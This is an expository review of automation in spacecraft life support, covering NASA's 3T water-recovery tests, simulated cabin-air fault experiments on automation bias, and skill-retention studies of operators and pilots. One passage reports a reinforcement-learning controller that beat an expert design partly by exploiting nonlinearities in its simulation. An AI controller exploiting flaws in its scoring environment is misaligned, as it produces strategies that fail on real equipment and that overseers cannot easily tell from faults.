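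In the spring of 2000, while NASA's team was testing the first two machines, a failing power supply repeatedly reset the control computers, which stopped the pumps. The microbes could survive only five or six hours without fresh wastewater, and one late-night reset killed the colonies before staff arrived in the morning. Growing new ones took two weeks. The team brought back round-the-clock shifts. After a weekend of further resets, it switched off the automatic control and ran the pumps at fixed settings, because it judged a hardware failure much less likely than another control failure. Even after engineers replaced the power supply, the team waited two weeks before reconnecting the software. It ended the night shifts only after the software detected a real fault, a failed pump.

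Network faults did more damage. About every six weeks, a corrupted packet of data stopped the sequencer. Messages piled up, and after about an hour the server that carried them crashed, as did the skills. The pumps and valves stayed at their last settings. These crashes always happened between the last check, at about 11 pm, and the arrival of staff about six hours later. Once, a pump emptied its tank and pushed air into the filter beds, which staff had to repack by hand. Another time, the reverse-osmosis machine sucked in air at high pressure, which ruined its membranes.

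Checks every six hours could not protect equipment that could fail in less time, so the engineers added a watchdog timer to each machine's controller. If the controller received nothing from the sequencer for five minutes, it put its machine into a safe state. Network faults caused no further harm for the rest of the test.

Other faults developed too slowly to notice easily. Pressure sensors, flow meters, a blower and a pump all wore out over months, often with intermittent symptoms. At first neither the water engineers nor the software engineers had the experience to tell a hardware fault from a software fault. After about six months they knew each machine well enough to do this much more easily. They also learned to recognise when a device was only taking a few seconds longer to start than it used to, and how to revive the microbes after the longest interruption a night-time power cut was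 likely to cause. The engineers therefore gained diagnostic skill while supervising a largely automatic system, but the system was experimental and broke down often, and they spent much of their time investigating it.

People also made mistakes that software could avoid. The film of microbes in the tubes kept growing, and staff had to blow part of it away with a burst of air before the tubes clogged. As the film matured, they had to come in at night and at weekends to do this. Several times they forgot or came late, and tubes clogged. Halfway through the test, the engineer in charge asked the 3T team to automate the job. The new scheduler checked the pressures every hour and treated the tubes that needed it most. By the end it was clearing a tube every hour, day and night, although a few became so blocked that people had to help with manual valves. Bonasso and colleagues say that staff could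 not have kept the microbes going through the second half of the test without the scheduler.

### Passing control back and forth

Dorais and colleagues define adjustable autonomy as an automatic system's ability to change its level of autonomy while running. A person, another system or the software itself can make the change. The level can refer to how complex a command the system will accept, how many of its parts run automatically, how long it can run alone, or when it will override a person.

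In the water system, engineers could command a single valve, start a whole procedure such as a purge, or stop and start the automatic operation of an entire machine. In the chamber test, a person could take over from the planner or the sequencer while the layers below kept working. For example, engineers could route the oxygen by hand and leave the carbon dioxide to the software. Their commands went through 3T, which did not overwrite them and kept monitoring the equipment. Engineers also suspended the injection of carbon dioxide into the plant chamber while people were inside.

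Partial control like this needs careful design. When staff cleared the microbe tubes by hand, the pressure often fell far enough to trigger an automatic shutdown. The engineers added a setting for use during this work that disabled the shutdown for 20 minutes but kept the low-pressure warning. A timer then restored the shutdown in case staff forgot to switch it back on. During those 20 minutes, a real loss of pressure would have produced only a warning, so someone had to be watching.

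Someone who takes over after hours of doing something else has to find out quickly what has been happening. Schreckenghost and colleagues concluded that current readings are not enough. The software should keep a record of recent trends and of its own actions, including the purpose and result of each. It should list the faults it has found and how it responded. It should use familiar names for operating modes and parts, such as "the blower valve" instead of "v0102". It should also show who is in command of what, because two people, or a person and a program, can issue conflicting commands. Ideally, it would also recognise situations it cannot handle.

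The water test fell well short of this. At first, its remote displays showed only readings from individual devices, and the main fault they could signal was a lost data connection. Towards the end, the engineers put the sequencer's log online so that people could see what it was doing and why. Nothing important went wrong during the two-week trial, so it did not show whether the log would help in an emergency.

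A good display doesn't help if nobody knows to look at it. *Distributed Operations among Human-Agent Teams for Testing Crew Water Recovery Systems* (Schreckenghost, Martin and colleagues, 2004) describes a later system at the same laboratory that paged the engineer on duty when it detected a fault. The first fault came at about 5.30 one morning, when the battery in the group's only pager was dead. Neither the engineer on duty nor the backup heard about it until they came to work. The group then realized that each role needed its own pager. It also noticed that people had come to rely on automatic paging and had stopped telephoning one another directly.

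The builders of 3T expected its success to erode the skills of the people who supervised it. In their account of the two tests, Schreckenghost and colleagues warned that engineers who lacked practice in responding to anomalies could lose that skill. Bonasso and colleagues expected future users to forget how to work the control screens, and to be less familiar with normal readings than people who watch a system closely. These were predictions, and neither test measured anyone's skill before and after.

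### Would simpler controllers do as well?

In 2003, Boulanger and Jones argued for simple, low-level control, and their argument applies directly to software like 3T. As Jones summarises it, they thought simple scheduling would work as well, and that a reliable control system has as few components as possible. On that view, an extra layer is justified only if it makes the whole system more reliable. Software also takes up 60 to 80 per cent of the effort in developing a complex control system, according to Honeywell and Boeing estimates cited by Boulanger and Overland (2004) in *Control System Architectures, Technologies, and Concepts*.

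Much of what happened in the water test supports them. The worst damage of 2001 began in the sequencer and the network, and a five-minute timer at the lowest level of control prevented a recurrence. The four machines also coordinated themselves with little help from higher levels, because each controller responded to its own levels and pressures. If the reverse-osmosis machine shut down, the evaporator ran out of brine and went into standby. The final stage detected no incoming water and did the same, while the microbe tank filled up and its feed pump slowed to a stop. Bonasso and colleagues themselves found most of the machines fairly easy to control individually, and said that this loose coupling made a planner unnecessary for coordinating them.

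The best argument for the upper layers is the scheduler that kept the microbe tubes open, since people could not keep up with that work. But it only sorted eight tubes by pressure and time since their last treatment, which a simple controller could also do. Coordination became harder as the machines affected one another more. One evaporator pump needed two versions of its procedure when the evaporator ran alone and seven when it was part of the whole system. A spacecraft that also grew food and burned waste would have many more such connections. The planner was useful in the chamber test, where crops, crew and incinerator shared the same gases.

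The test cannot show whether this approach is more reliable than simple controllers, because nobody ran the same machines with simple controllers for the same time. It does suggest ensuring that each machine can make itself safe without help before adding higher-level control, so that a failure in that control would reduce efficiency but not damage equipment. A crew would also have longer to work out what had gone wrong.

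### Learned controllers and digital twins

The 3T team took some of this advice. By 2007 it had redesigned the system around small controllers built into the hardware, with spares that could take over when one failed. Bonasso's *A Distributed 3T Control System to Manage Readiness Testing* describes the system's use on a wastewater distiller in a year-long test, where people could again take over all or part of it.

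Other researchers tried to have software develop its own control strategy. They needed a simulator because a program learning by trial and error would repeatedly wreck a real machine. Kortenkamp and Bell (2003) built one that models the crew, crops, air, water, food and power, and includes random variation and malfunctions. They demonstrated it with a genetic algorithm, which generates many candidate strategies, keeps the best and recombines them.

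In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a score and adjusts its behaviour to raise the score over time. Jones describes two examples from 2004, both tested only in simulation. Quasny and Pyeatt's program learned to manage water well enough that a shortage no longer ended the simulated mission. Klein and colleagues' controller beat one designed by an expert and found strategies that were not obvious. It did so partly by exploiting nonlinearities in the simulation, where a small change in a setting has a disproportionate effect. If the real equipment behaves differently there, the advantage could disappear. Strategies that are not obvious are also harder for a crew to supervise, because people cannot easily tell a clever move from a fault.

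Emergencies are particularly difficult for learning programs. Between 2007 and 2015, Miyajima, Nakane and colleagues combined automatic scheduling with several learning programs, one for each part of the system. According to Jones, the programs could do most of their learning while in operation but had to be trained for emergencies beforehand. In simulation, the combined system handled a malfunction, but with a delay.

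Fault-detecting software has developed in a similar way. In 2004 Biswas and colleagues used a model of a reverse-osmosis machine to test a program that finds and identifies faults. The following year they described a controller designed to adapt when equipment fails, for a computer model of a lunar habitat with four astronauts on a 90-day stay. UTC Aerospace Systems compared seven techniques and chose a Bayesian network for the deep-space system it was designing in 2018. The network would calculate how probable each possible cause of a fault is, given the symptoms.

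A digital twin is a computer model of a specific machine that engineers keep up to date with data from that machine. Dorais and colleagues proposed something close to this for a Mars base in the late 1990s. The crew could use simulations to try out a change before making it, such as planting more wheat and less rice. The same simulations could help reveal faults. If a heater warmed the simulated room but not the actual one, either the heater or the temperature sensor was probably broken.

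The water test shows why this is difficult. As the equipment aged, its sensors drifted, so engineers had to recalculate the formulas that turned their signals into readings, and its membranes needed cleaning twice as often. A model that matched the equipment on the first day would no longer have matched it a few months later, even if nothing had broken. Someone would then have to decide whether to repair the equipment or correct the model, which takes the same familiarity with the equipment that the water engineers needed six months to acquire.

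## Taking over a simulated cabin-air system when automatic advice fails

The engineers who built 3T expected people supervising it to lose some of their skill, but they did not measure anyone's performance. Psychologists have measured performance in the laboratory, using a computer simulation of a spacecraft's air system. The experimenter can make a valve fail at a chosen moment and withdraw the software that helps the operator diagnose the fault. Most participants were students with a few hours of training, so their scores are a poor guide to how well astronauts would do. Comparisons between kinds of automatic help are more useful.

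### The Cabin Air Management System

The simulator, the Cabin Air Management System (CAMS), comes from research funded by the European Space Agency on maintaining skills during long spaceflights. In his University of Hull thesis, *Human Skill Maintenance in Complex Work Environments*, Sauer (1997) credits his second supervisor, David Wastell, with writing the experimental software.

Sauer, Hockey and Wastell describe the simulated cabin-air system in *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention*. Automatic controllers keep five properties of the air within limits: oxygen between 19.0 and 20.5 per cent, carbon dioxide between 0.1 and 1.5 per cent, pressure between 970 and 1,040 millibars, temperature between 18.5 and 23 °C, and humidity between 36 and 44 per cent. Each controller acts when its variable reaches a set point at the edge of a narrower normal range. The operator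 watches the controllers and takes over by hand when something breaks. An experimenter can program up to 18 faults, including leaks, blocked valves, valves that will not close, and controllers that fail to act at their set points.

The five variables affect one another. For example, higher pressure warms the cabin, while an inflow of liquid nitrogen cools it. Correcting one variable by hand therefore disturbs others, and Sauer and colleagues warn that an operator who does not understand these links can create new problems. The operator must also acknowledge alarms (a false one sounds about every four minutes) and write down the oxygen tank level every three minutes without a reminder. Performance on these secondary tasks shows how much attention the main task leaves.

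To fit several faults into an hour, the designers greatly sped up the processes and exaggerated some of the interactions. The carbon dioxide limit of 1.5 per cent corresponds to about 11 mmHg, nearly four times NASA's limit for a one-hour average. In the 100-cubic-metre cabin described earlier, four people would take about 16 hours to raise the level from zero to that limit. In the Hull experiment, a fault lasted five to ten minutes. People in the simulator therefore have much less time to respond than a crew would normally have after a scrubber failed.

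### One fault from start to finish

One fault in CAMS is a carbon dioxide scrubber that no longer removes enough gas. Normally, when the carbon dioxide level reaches the upper set point, the controller switches the scrubber on and the level falls. With a weak scrubber, the level keeps rising. The operator may notice this before any alarm sounds, because the display marks a zone between the normal and forbidden ranges, and a reading deep in that zone is an early warning.

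She then has to find the cause. A graph of the past four minutes shows a steady climb, but a broken scrubber and a failed controller that never switched the scrubber on would produce the same curve. The scrubber's icon shows whether it is running. If it is off, she can switch it on by hand, and if the level then falls, the controller is probably at fault. If it is on and the level still rises, the scrubber is more likely to be at fault.

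Next she orders a repair from a menu. The repair takes one minute, during which she cannot order another. The simulator does not show whether she chose correctly, so she has to watch the readings to find out. Meanwhile, she could in principle dilute the carbon dioxide by venting cabin air and replacing it with fresh oxygen and nitrogen. But venting lowers the pressure, and the nitrogen cools the cabin, so she would have three or four variables to watch instead of one.

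Taking over becomes harder when several controllers fail together. *Design of an Adaptive Human-Machine System* (Zhang, Yin and Wang, 2017) describes an experiment in which seven graduate students controlled one, three or four variables by hand in a simplified version of the simulator. The students were chosen because they had performed consistently well during more than ten hours of training. Even so, their ratings of effort, anxiety and fatigue changed significantly with the number of variables. A program used recordings of their brain and heart activity to sort their workload into five levels with about 80 per cent accuracy. The researchers then tested, only in simulation, a form of adjustable autonomy in which a computer used these estimates to set how many variables the person controlled. The joint performance of person and computer improved.

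### Why the most automatic adviser did not produce the worst takeover

Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues (2002), in *Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world*, added an automatic adviser to the cabin simulator, an expert system that reasoned from a model of the equipment. It offered three levels of help. At the low level, it guided operators in finding the fault themselves. At the medium level, it diagnosed the fault and recommended recovery steps, which the operator carried out. At the high level, it also carried out the recovery, subject to the operator's approval or veto. In 10 per cent of trials the adviser failed completely, and the operator had to manage without it.

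While the adviser worked, operators diagnosed faults faster and more accurately and reported a lower workload. When it failed, they took longer to identify faults. This loss was greater at the medium level of automation than at the high level, although people had the least to do at the high level and should, on Bainbridge's argument, have lost the most there.

The researchers found a likely reason in their records of which readings people looked at. Operators at the medium level had to carry out each recovery by hand. At the high level, the software did that work, and the operators used the time to examine the system and assess the fault. This gave them more practice at what they had to do when the automatic advice failed. Lorenz and colleagues concluded that designers need not choose a lower level of automation to keep operators aware of what is happening, provided that the display makes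 the relevant readings easy to check. *Display integration enhances information sampling and decision making in automated fault management*, a follow-up paper by Lorenz, Di Nocera and Parasuraman (2002), states its finding about the display in its title.

Two features of the experiment weaken this result. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, point out that the high-level adviser always waited a fixed time for a veto before it acted. Agreeing quickly did not speed up the repair, so operators could check the system during the wait without delaying the recovery. At the medium level, checking did delay it. The compulsory pause may have been what encouraged people to examine the system, and an adviser that acted as soon as someone clicked "approve" might not have had the same effect. Participants also improved markedly with practice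 during the experiment, which makes the levels harder to compare.

The adviser also failed in one trial out of ten, often enough to give its users regular practice at working alone, much as Bainbridge recommended, and good reason to stay alert. A crew whose adviser had worked for a year without failing would have had neither. The experiment does show that doing more by hand does not necessarily leave people better prepared, since some manual work takes attention away from understanding the fault.

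### Two hours of help, then none

Manzey and colleagues used a revised version of the same simulator and removed the veto timer. They trained 56 engineering students on one day and tested them on the next, in five blocks of 40 minutes with at least six faults in each. Everyone worked without help in the first block. In the next three blocks, 14 students still worked alone, and three other groups of 14 each received a different aid. One aid gave only a diagnosis. Another added a list of actions for the student to carry out. The third carried out the actions itself once the student approved. In the final block, all the students worked alone again.

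In this version an alarm announced each fault, so the students did not have to detect it. They had to find the cause among nine possible malfunctions of the oxygen and nitrogen equipment, order the repair, and control the affected equipment by hand during the minute the repair took, unless the third aid did this for them. They could check a diagnosis by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs, which each stayed visible for ten seconds. Most faults needed two to four readings. The most complex also required the student to change something in the system and watch the result.

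The aids helped students diagnose and manage faults. In the first block, the four groups correctly diagnosed between 81 and 87 per cent of faults at the first attempt. With an aid, students reached about 100 per cent, compared with 91 per cent for those who continued without one. The aid that also carried out the recovery produced the best control and the fastest repairs.

| Aid | Average time to a correct repair order | Average time oxygen was out of range | Students who accepted a wrong diagnosis |
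|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 28.3 s | 142.5 s | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and list of actions | 28.5 s | 137.6 s | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosis, then automatic recovery on approval | 20.9 s | 103.1 s | 5 of 14 |

All three aids supplied the same diagnoses, so the faster repair orders in the bottom row came from students approving them sooner. For the most complex faults, these students tended to skip the test that would have confirmed the diagnosis. They also improved quickly at a lesser task, recording carbon dioxide levels on time. The automation again freed some of their attention, but they used less of it to examine the fault than Lorenz's high-level operators had. This difference fits the suspicion that the veto timer mattered.

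Without the aids in the last block, students diagnosed about as accurately as in the first block and significantly faster, even though software had supplied every diagnosis for two hours. Checking its answers had probably given them practice, since on average they looked at more than 90 per cent of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis.

In manual control, by contrast, students who had carried out recoveries themselves kept oxygen in range considerably better in the last block than in the first, while students whose aid had done this for them got slightly worse. The difference was barely statistically significant, and it appeared in a comparison that pooled the other two aided groups. Manzey and colleagues call the evidence weak. The difference also reflects missed practice more than the loss of an established skill, because nobody had worked on the task for more than a day when the experiment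 began.

Other experiments had similar results. Manzey and colleagues cite Endsley and Kiris, who in 1995 gave people automatic support on a planning task and then took it away. Decisions became slower, especially for people whose expert system had needed only their consent. In 1999 Endsley and Kaber found that returning to manual work was hardest after automation that carried out actions. Manzey and colleagues also claim agreement with Lorenz and colleagues. That is hard to reconcile with the better takeover at the high level of automation, unless they mean controlling the cabin rather than identifying faults.

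These results fit the idea that diagnosing a fault and running equipment by hand are different skills. A crew that checks its software's diagnoses may stay fairly good at diagnosis, but it will get no better at holding the oxygen level steady unless someone sometimes does that by hand.

### Following a wrong diagnosis

Operators can easily tell when an automatic aid stops working, but they may not notice when it gives wrong advice. Near the end of the fourth block, Manzey and colleagues introduced a fault that the aid misdiagnosed. The aid had made no earlier mistakes, but the experimenters had told students that it was not perfect and that they should check its diagnoses before ordering a repair. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 without one identified the fault correctly.

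Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept an automatic recommendation instead of examining the evidence oneself. Making people check may not be enough to prevent it, because 11 of the 18 had already looked at every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. They had spent no longer on each reading than when the aid was right, while students who caught the error slowed down when the readings did not fit. The researchers suspected that many of those who missed it had looked at the readings without taking them in.

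They tested this with another 88 engineering students, all of whom used the aid that carried out the recovery. As soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the student answered questions about the readings. Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six had not checked everything. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much lower. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway and could not explain why. Of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked.

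The size of this effect varies a good deal. In two earlier experiments with the same kind of task, Bahner, Manzey and their co-workers found that 21 per cent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in one and 75 per cent in the other. The problem affects pilots as well as students. Manzey and colleagues describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots received automatic advice about ice on the wings or tail. Accurate advice considerably increased the number of correct decisions. The pilots did worse with wrong advice than with none, even though they could feel the aircraft behaving in a way that contradicted the advice. The harm was greater when the aid told them what to do as well as where the ice was.

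None of this means that a crew would do better without an adviser. With the figures from the first Berlin experiment, a rough calculation shows how good one has to be. Suppose that it gives a wrong diagnosis in a fraction w of faults, that people always succeed when it is right, and that they follow it in 18 out of 42 cases, or 43 per cent, when it is wrong. Their overall success rate is then

1 − 0.43 × w

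Students without help succeeded 91 per cent of the time. If w is the fraction of faults on which an adviser is wrong, students with the adviser do equally well when 0.43 × w = 0.09, which gives w ≈ 0.21. On these figures, an adviser improves diagnosis as long as it is wrong less than about one time in five. The Berlin aid was wrong on one of 19 faults, which gives an expected success rate of nearly 98 per cent.

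The calculation's main weakness is that it treats all mistakes as equally serious. In the simulator, a student who orders the wrong repair sees the warning light stay red and can try again. On a spacecraft, a wrong repair could use up the only spare or disable a working machine. People would also learn to distrust automatic advice that was wrong one time in five, so they would not keep following 43 per cent of its errors. The case for automatic advice is still strong for routine faults. The danger is the rare fault that the software misdiagnoses but the crew would have recognised on its own.

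### Experience of a mistake as training

The second Berlin experiment also tested early exposure to a wrong diagnosis as a countermeasure. Half of the 88 students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of their session, and all 88 received one at the end. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. Students with the early experience also checked more of the necessary readings in the meantime, 97.4 per cent against 92.0 per cent.

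The number of correct diagnoses the aid had given before the final mistake, five or 20, made no significant difference. This is evidence against the idea that people grow more careless the longer an aid works well, at least over two hours. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had earlier described an experiment with the same design and main result. It may well be the same experiment, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

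For training, this suggests letting astronauts see their diagnostic software make a convincing mistake before launch, and perhaps again during the voyage with simulated faults. The students evidently benefited less from a warning in words than from the experience. But they had that experience at most two hours before it mattered, and it is unknown whether it would still make someone careful a year later. An aid that made deliberate mistakes too often could also lead a crew to ignore good advice.

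### What the simulator leaves out

Students in the Berlin experiments had to recognise which of nine known faults had occurred. They knew that each fault had its own symptoms and that the correct repair was on the menu. There was no such list of faults and repairs for the station's cooling failure in 2013, so good performance in the simulator does not show that a crew could manage a failure of that kind, with or without software.

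A NASA memorandum uses that cooling failure and the oxygen generator's 2010 breakdown to list what a Mars crew may have to do in response to an anomaly. It also compares simulated environments by how realistic they are, what researchers can use them for, and how expert the participants need to be. Experiments with student participants and a simplified cabin are well suited to isolating one feature of an adviser, such as a veto timer. A test of open-ended diagnosis would need more realistic equipment and people who know it well.

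Another limitation is that the experiment provided only two hours of assistance. Manzey and colleagues note that in real work the effects of automation develop over months and years, and that their experiment may have underestimated how hard people find it to return to manual control. Longer experience might also help, since operators may come to know how a system behaves, as the engineers in NASA's 16-month water test did. The experiment was too short to show which effect would be stronger.

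Researchers also disagree about whether levels of automation are the right thing to vary. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such scales predict performance in complex work or help engineers design highly automated systems. The two cabin experiments partly support that doubt. Both had a high-level adviser that diagnosed the fault and carried out the recovery with the operator's consent, but people examined the system more closely with one adviser, while with the other they approved diagnoses faster and skipped tests. The advisers differed in how consent worked, which a scale of levels can easily miss.

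### Assistants in a simulated Mars mission

Newer assistants use artificial intelligence to help crews maintain equipment, and researchers have begun testing them outside the laboratory. The Austrian Space Forum (OeWF) included one such project in AMADEE-24, a simulated Mars expedition. The project, listed in OeWF's *AMADEE-24 Science Series* as "Staying Alive – The Role of AI in Crew Performance and Their Perception", starts from the premise that tools based on recent advances could help long-duration crews maintain critical systems.

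The title mentions crew performance and crew members' opinions of the assistance. Neither tests how the crew would manage once the assistance was gone. To test that, researchers would have to remove the assistance after the crew had grown used to it and then introduce a fault, as the Berlin group did in its final block.

Opinions are a particularly weak substitute for such a test. In the second Berlin experiment, students who encountered an early mistake by the aid lost trust in it. Their trust ratings rose again as it gave correct diagnoses, but they did not check it any less. The three students who reported a normal nitrogen flow would presumably have said, if asked, that they had checked the aid's diagnosis and found nothing wrong.

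## Unpractised skills: retention tests and the Mir collision of 1997

The Berlin students used their automatic adviser for two hours, but a flight to Mars takes about seven months. To measure how much of a skill people retain over that time, researchers have to train them, keep them away from the task for months and test them again. Few have done this, because it is hard to keep a group of participants together. The closest test for life support used the same simulated cabin-air system as the Berlin experiments.

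### Eight months away from the simulator

Sauer and colleagues recruited 25 students and staff at the University of Hull, mostly engineers and chemists, who met the basic criteria for selecting trainee astronauts. Each received about six hours of training. Thirteen learned to follow the steps in a fault-finding guide. If they asked how the subsystems affected one another, the instructor told them following the procedures was the most efficient way to manage the system. The other twelve learned how the system worked. The instructor had them predict the symptoms of each fault and then explain what happened, and challenged explanations that did not fit. Both groups practised the same faults, and both could consult the guide during the tests.

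The tests included practised faults, new faults of a similar kind, and much harder faults in which a control panel failed along with the equipment it controlled. In these harder faults the repair menu also stopped working, so the operator had to find an indirect way to keep the cabin within limits. For example, if the cooler and the temperature panel both failed, she could let in liquid nitrogen to cool the air.

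Participants took the first test soon after training. Eight months later, 17 of them returned without having practised. After a reminder of their tasks and three minutes to warm up, they worked for an hour.

| Measure | First test | Eight months later | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time readings were out of limits, overall | 5.2% | 3.0% | Yes |
| – during practised faults | 0.4% | 0.9% | Yes |
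| – during new faults | 2.4% | 1.9% | No |
| – during control panel failures | 12.8% | 6.2% | Yes |
| Faults misdiagnosed at first attempt | 13.1% | 18.2% | No |
| Time to a correct diagnosis | 101 s | 122 s | Yes |
| Oxygen tank readings missed | 10.9% | 14.9% | No |
| Knowledge of the system (out of 6) | 1.6 | 2.5 | Yes |

Overall, people kept the cabin within limits better than before, and the researchers did not find the general decline they had expected. Participants got worse at controlling the practised faults but still made few errors on them. They also took longer to diagnose faults. Almost all of the increase came from the group trained on procedures, whose average time rose from 92 to 131 seconds. The average for the group trained on how the system worked rose only from 109 to 113 seconds.

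Sauer and colleagues suspected that the procedure group had used the extra time to look up steps they had forgotten, but had not recorded how often anyone opened the guide. If they are right, a good manual can make up for some forgetting, as long as the crew has time to read it during a failure.

Neither kind of training was clearly better. The system-trained group knew far more, scoring 2.6 out of 6 in the first test against 0.7 for the other group, but did not control the cabin significantly better. Its members switched more subsystems to manual than they could manage and sometimes intervened with little reason, which the researchers suspected was due to overconfidence. Training astronauts to understand their life-support system may therefore make them more inclined to interfere with it.

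Surprisingly, participants handled the hardest faults better after eight months away. The researchers had questioned them about control panel failures after the first test. They tried not to give away any solutions, but the questions may have made participants think about these failures and realise they could cope with them. In the second test, participants took manual action almost twice as often.

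They also concentrated more on the main task when it was hardest. The researchers measured this by comparing how two scores had changed between the tests, after putting both on the same scale:

selectivity = change in alarm response time − change in control errors

A positive selectivity value means that control of the cabin had improved relative to the response to alarms. Selectivity rose significantly only for the control panel failures. Putting cabin control ahead of alarms is a sensible way to cope with a hard problem, but on a spacecraft it could delay the response to a second problem.

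With only 17 people, the experiment could easily have missed a real decline. Its statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect that exists, ranged from 0.12 to 0.52 across the comparisons. The rise in wrong first diagnoses, about four more among some 85 diagnoses, may therefore be real even though it was not significant. Sauer and colleagues counter that most of the changes were small, so a larger sample would probably not have revealed serious forgetting.

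The comparison of training methods is particularly weak because only seven of the 12 system-trained participants returned for the second test. Everyone who took that test also knew that faults were coming, whereas astronauts who had seen none for eight months would not expect one.

### Three cosmonauts and 135 days of practice

Sauer also tested three Russian research cosmonauts who spent 135 days sealed in a simulator of the Mir space station. They worked on the cabin-air system for an hour three times a week, with six faults in each session. Because they practised regularly, the experiment shows what practice can and cannot maintain during a long confinement, rather than how skills decay without it.

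Sauer (1999), in *Maintenance of complex performance during a 135-day spaceflight simulation*, reported that the crew adjusted successfully overall, with some temporary disruptions. According to his thesis, all three crew members missed fewer tank readings as the mission went on. Two of them at first controlled the faults they had practised before the mission better than unfamiliar ones, but this difference disappeared in the second half of the mission.

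As the weeks passed, however, the cosmonauts opened the graph of recent trends less often and, when nothing was wrong, checked the flow meters less. Experienced operators may need fewer readings, but Sauer doubted that this fully explained the change, because the cosmonauts cut back most when the system was running normally, which is when routine checks can catch a fault early. He thought they had moved from anticipating problems to reacting to them. If so, three hours of practice a week kept up their ability to deal with a fault but not their habit of looking for one, and in a real cabin they would lose some of the time available to respond before they noticed a problem.

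This evidence is thin because there were only three cosmonauts and no comparison group outside the chamber. One of the three also showed signs of strain. About four weeks in, he began using only the extreme ends of the scales for effort, anxiety and fatigue, and his diagnostic errors varied widely from week to week.

### Steering lasts longer than remembering the steps

Research on skill retention distinguishes continuous control, such as steering or holding a temperature steady, from procedures made up of separate steps. Sauer and colleagues note that over long periods people lose very little of their skill at continuous control but forget more of the procedures.

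*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they were significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of which steps remained, calculating in their heads, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations. American rules reflect this difference. A pilot without passengers can still fly by sight after almost two years without flying, but can fly on instruments only after a gap of six months or less.

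This and the Hull results count against Bainbridge's view that fine manual control was especially likely to deteriorate. In the Hull tests, people controlled the cabin about as well as before but diagnosed faults more slowly. Diagnosis may last better in people who reason from an understanding of the system than in those who rely on remembered rules, though the Hull evidence for this comes from the seven system-trained people who returned.

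It is harder to say what eight months of forgetting implies for a voyage of two or three years. Barshi, Dempsey and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of Long-Duration Space Flight on Training Retention and Transfer*, a NASA report, note that forgetting generally follows a power function, which can be written as

amount retained = a × t^(−b)

where t is the time since learning, a depends on how well people learned the material, and b on how fast they forget it. Loss is rapid at first and then slows. If b were 0.2, for example, a person would lose about a third of what remained after one month by the eighth month, and only a fifth of the rest by the end of the second year. On such a curve, an eight-month test would catch most of the loss. But much of the research behind it concerned facts such as foreign vocabulary and people's names, and nobody has shown that skill with a life-support system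 follows the same curve.

### NASA's tests of astronauts

Barshi and colleagues trained 11 astronaut candidates, nine people chosen to resemble astronauts, and 26 engineering students to type four-digit numbers, then tested their retention six and eight months later. Participants still typed the numbers they had practised faster than new ones, even when they had to use the other hand or translate letters into digits first.

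The experiment isolates a long gap in practice, but typing numbers is far simpler than working out why a scrubber has failed. Comparing old numbers with new ones shows that some benefit of training survived, but not how much was lost. A second task in the same project tested memory for names and locations after one or seven intervening trials, so it did not measure forgetting over months.

The comparison between groups is more useful. The astronaut candidates and similar participants did consistently better than the students, and extra mental load affected the two groups differently, so the researchers concluded that student results could not predict how astronauts perform under such load. This is a reason for caution about the Berlin experiments and, to a lesser degree, the Hull one. The 2019 results come from the ground phase, and Barshi and colleagues left open whether astronauts' performance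 on Earth predicts their performance in space.

Moore, Dilda and colleagues (2019), in *Long-duration spaceflight adversely affects post-landing operator proficiency*, tested eight astronauts before launch and again on the day they returned from an average of 171 days on the space station. The tests included reaction time, memory, tracking a moving target with a mouse, and driving a simulated car along a winding mountain road.

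On landing day the astronauts spent 26 per cent of the drive in the wrong lane, compared with 9 per cent before the mission. Their reaction time, memory and simple tracking had not changed, but their average tracking error nearly doubled when they had to type codes at the same time. They were back to normal within about four days.

The astronauts went an average of 245 days between their last test before launch and their first after landing. To check whether lack of practice explained the decline, the researchers gave 12 people on Earth the same tests with an equally long gap. They did not get worse, and neither did another nine people who stayed awake for 30 hours. Moore and colleagues concluded that spaceflight itself had temporarily affected the astronauts, probably through a combination of small changes in balance, movement and the ability to handle two tasks at once.

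The people who stayed on Earth therefore provide limited evidence that certain skills survive eight months without practice on a test. All 12 held driving licences, and the study design did not stop them from driving in the meantime. From the start, they had also spent more time in the wrong lane and driven faster than the astronauts, so the groups were not closely matched.

Judging by the astronauts' results, a Mars crew that had forgotten nothing might still be clumsy and easily overloaded in its first days on the planet, when it would have to start up unfamiliar equipment.

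### Pilots and doctors who work with automation every day

The Hull participants did not see the simulator for eight months. Astronauts, by contrast, would live beside their life-support system and supervise it, so they would get some practice, though perhaps the wrong kind. Airline pilots are in a similar position.

Casner and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, in a full flight simulator. The pilots flew with the autopilot, then by hand with a display that told them which way to steer, and then by hand without that display. Only two of the 16 practised flying by hand without the display even occasionally. Nevertheless, taking away the aids made no significant difference to how well they kept to their course, speed and altitude while arriving and approaching the runway. They had more trouble when they broke off a landing to go around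 again. In one of the hand-flown versions, they missed 12 of 32 speed targets.

The pilots also had more frequent and more serious problems with the thinking that manual flight requires. All 16 had learned to navigate by radio beacons during their training, but none still practised it. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, they strayed from five of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of almost 4,700 feet. They also struggled to recognise instrument failures after the experimenters secretly disabled the warnings.

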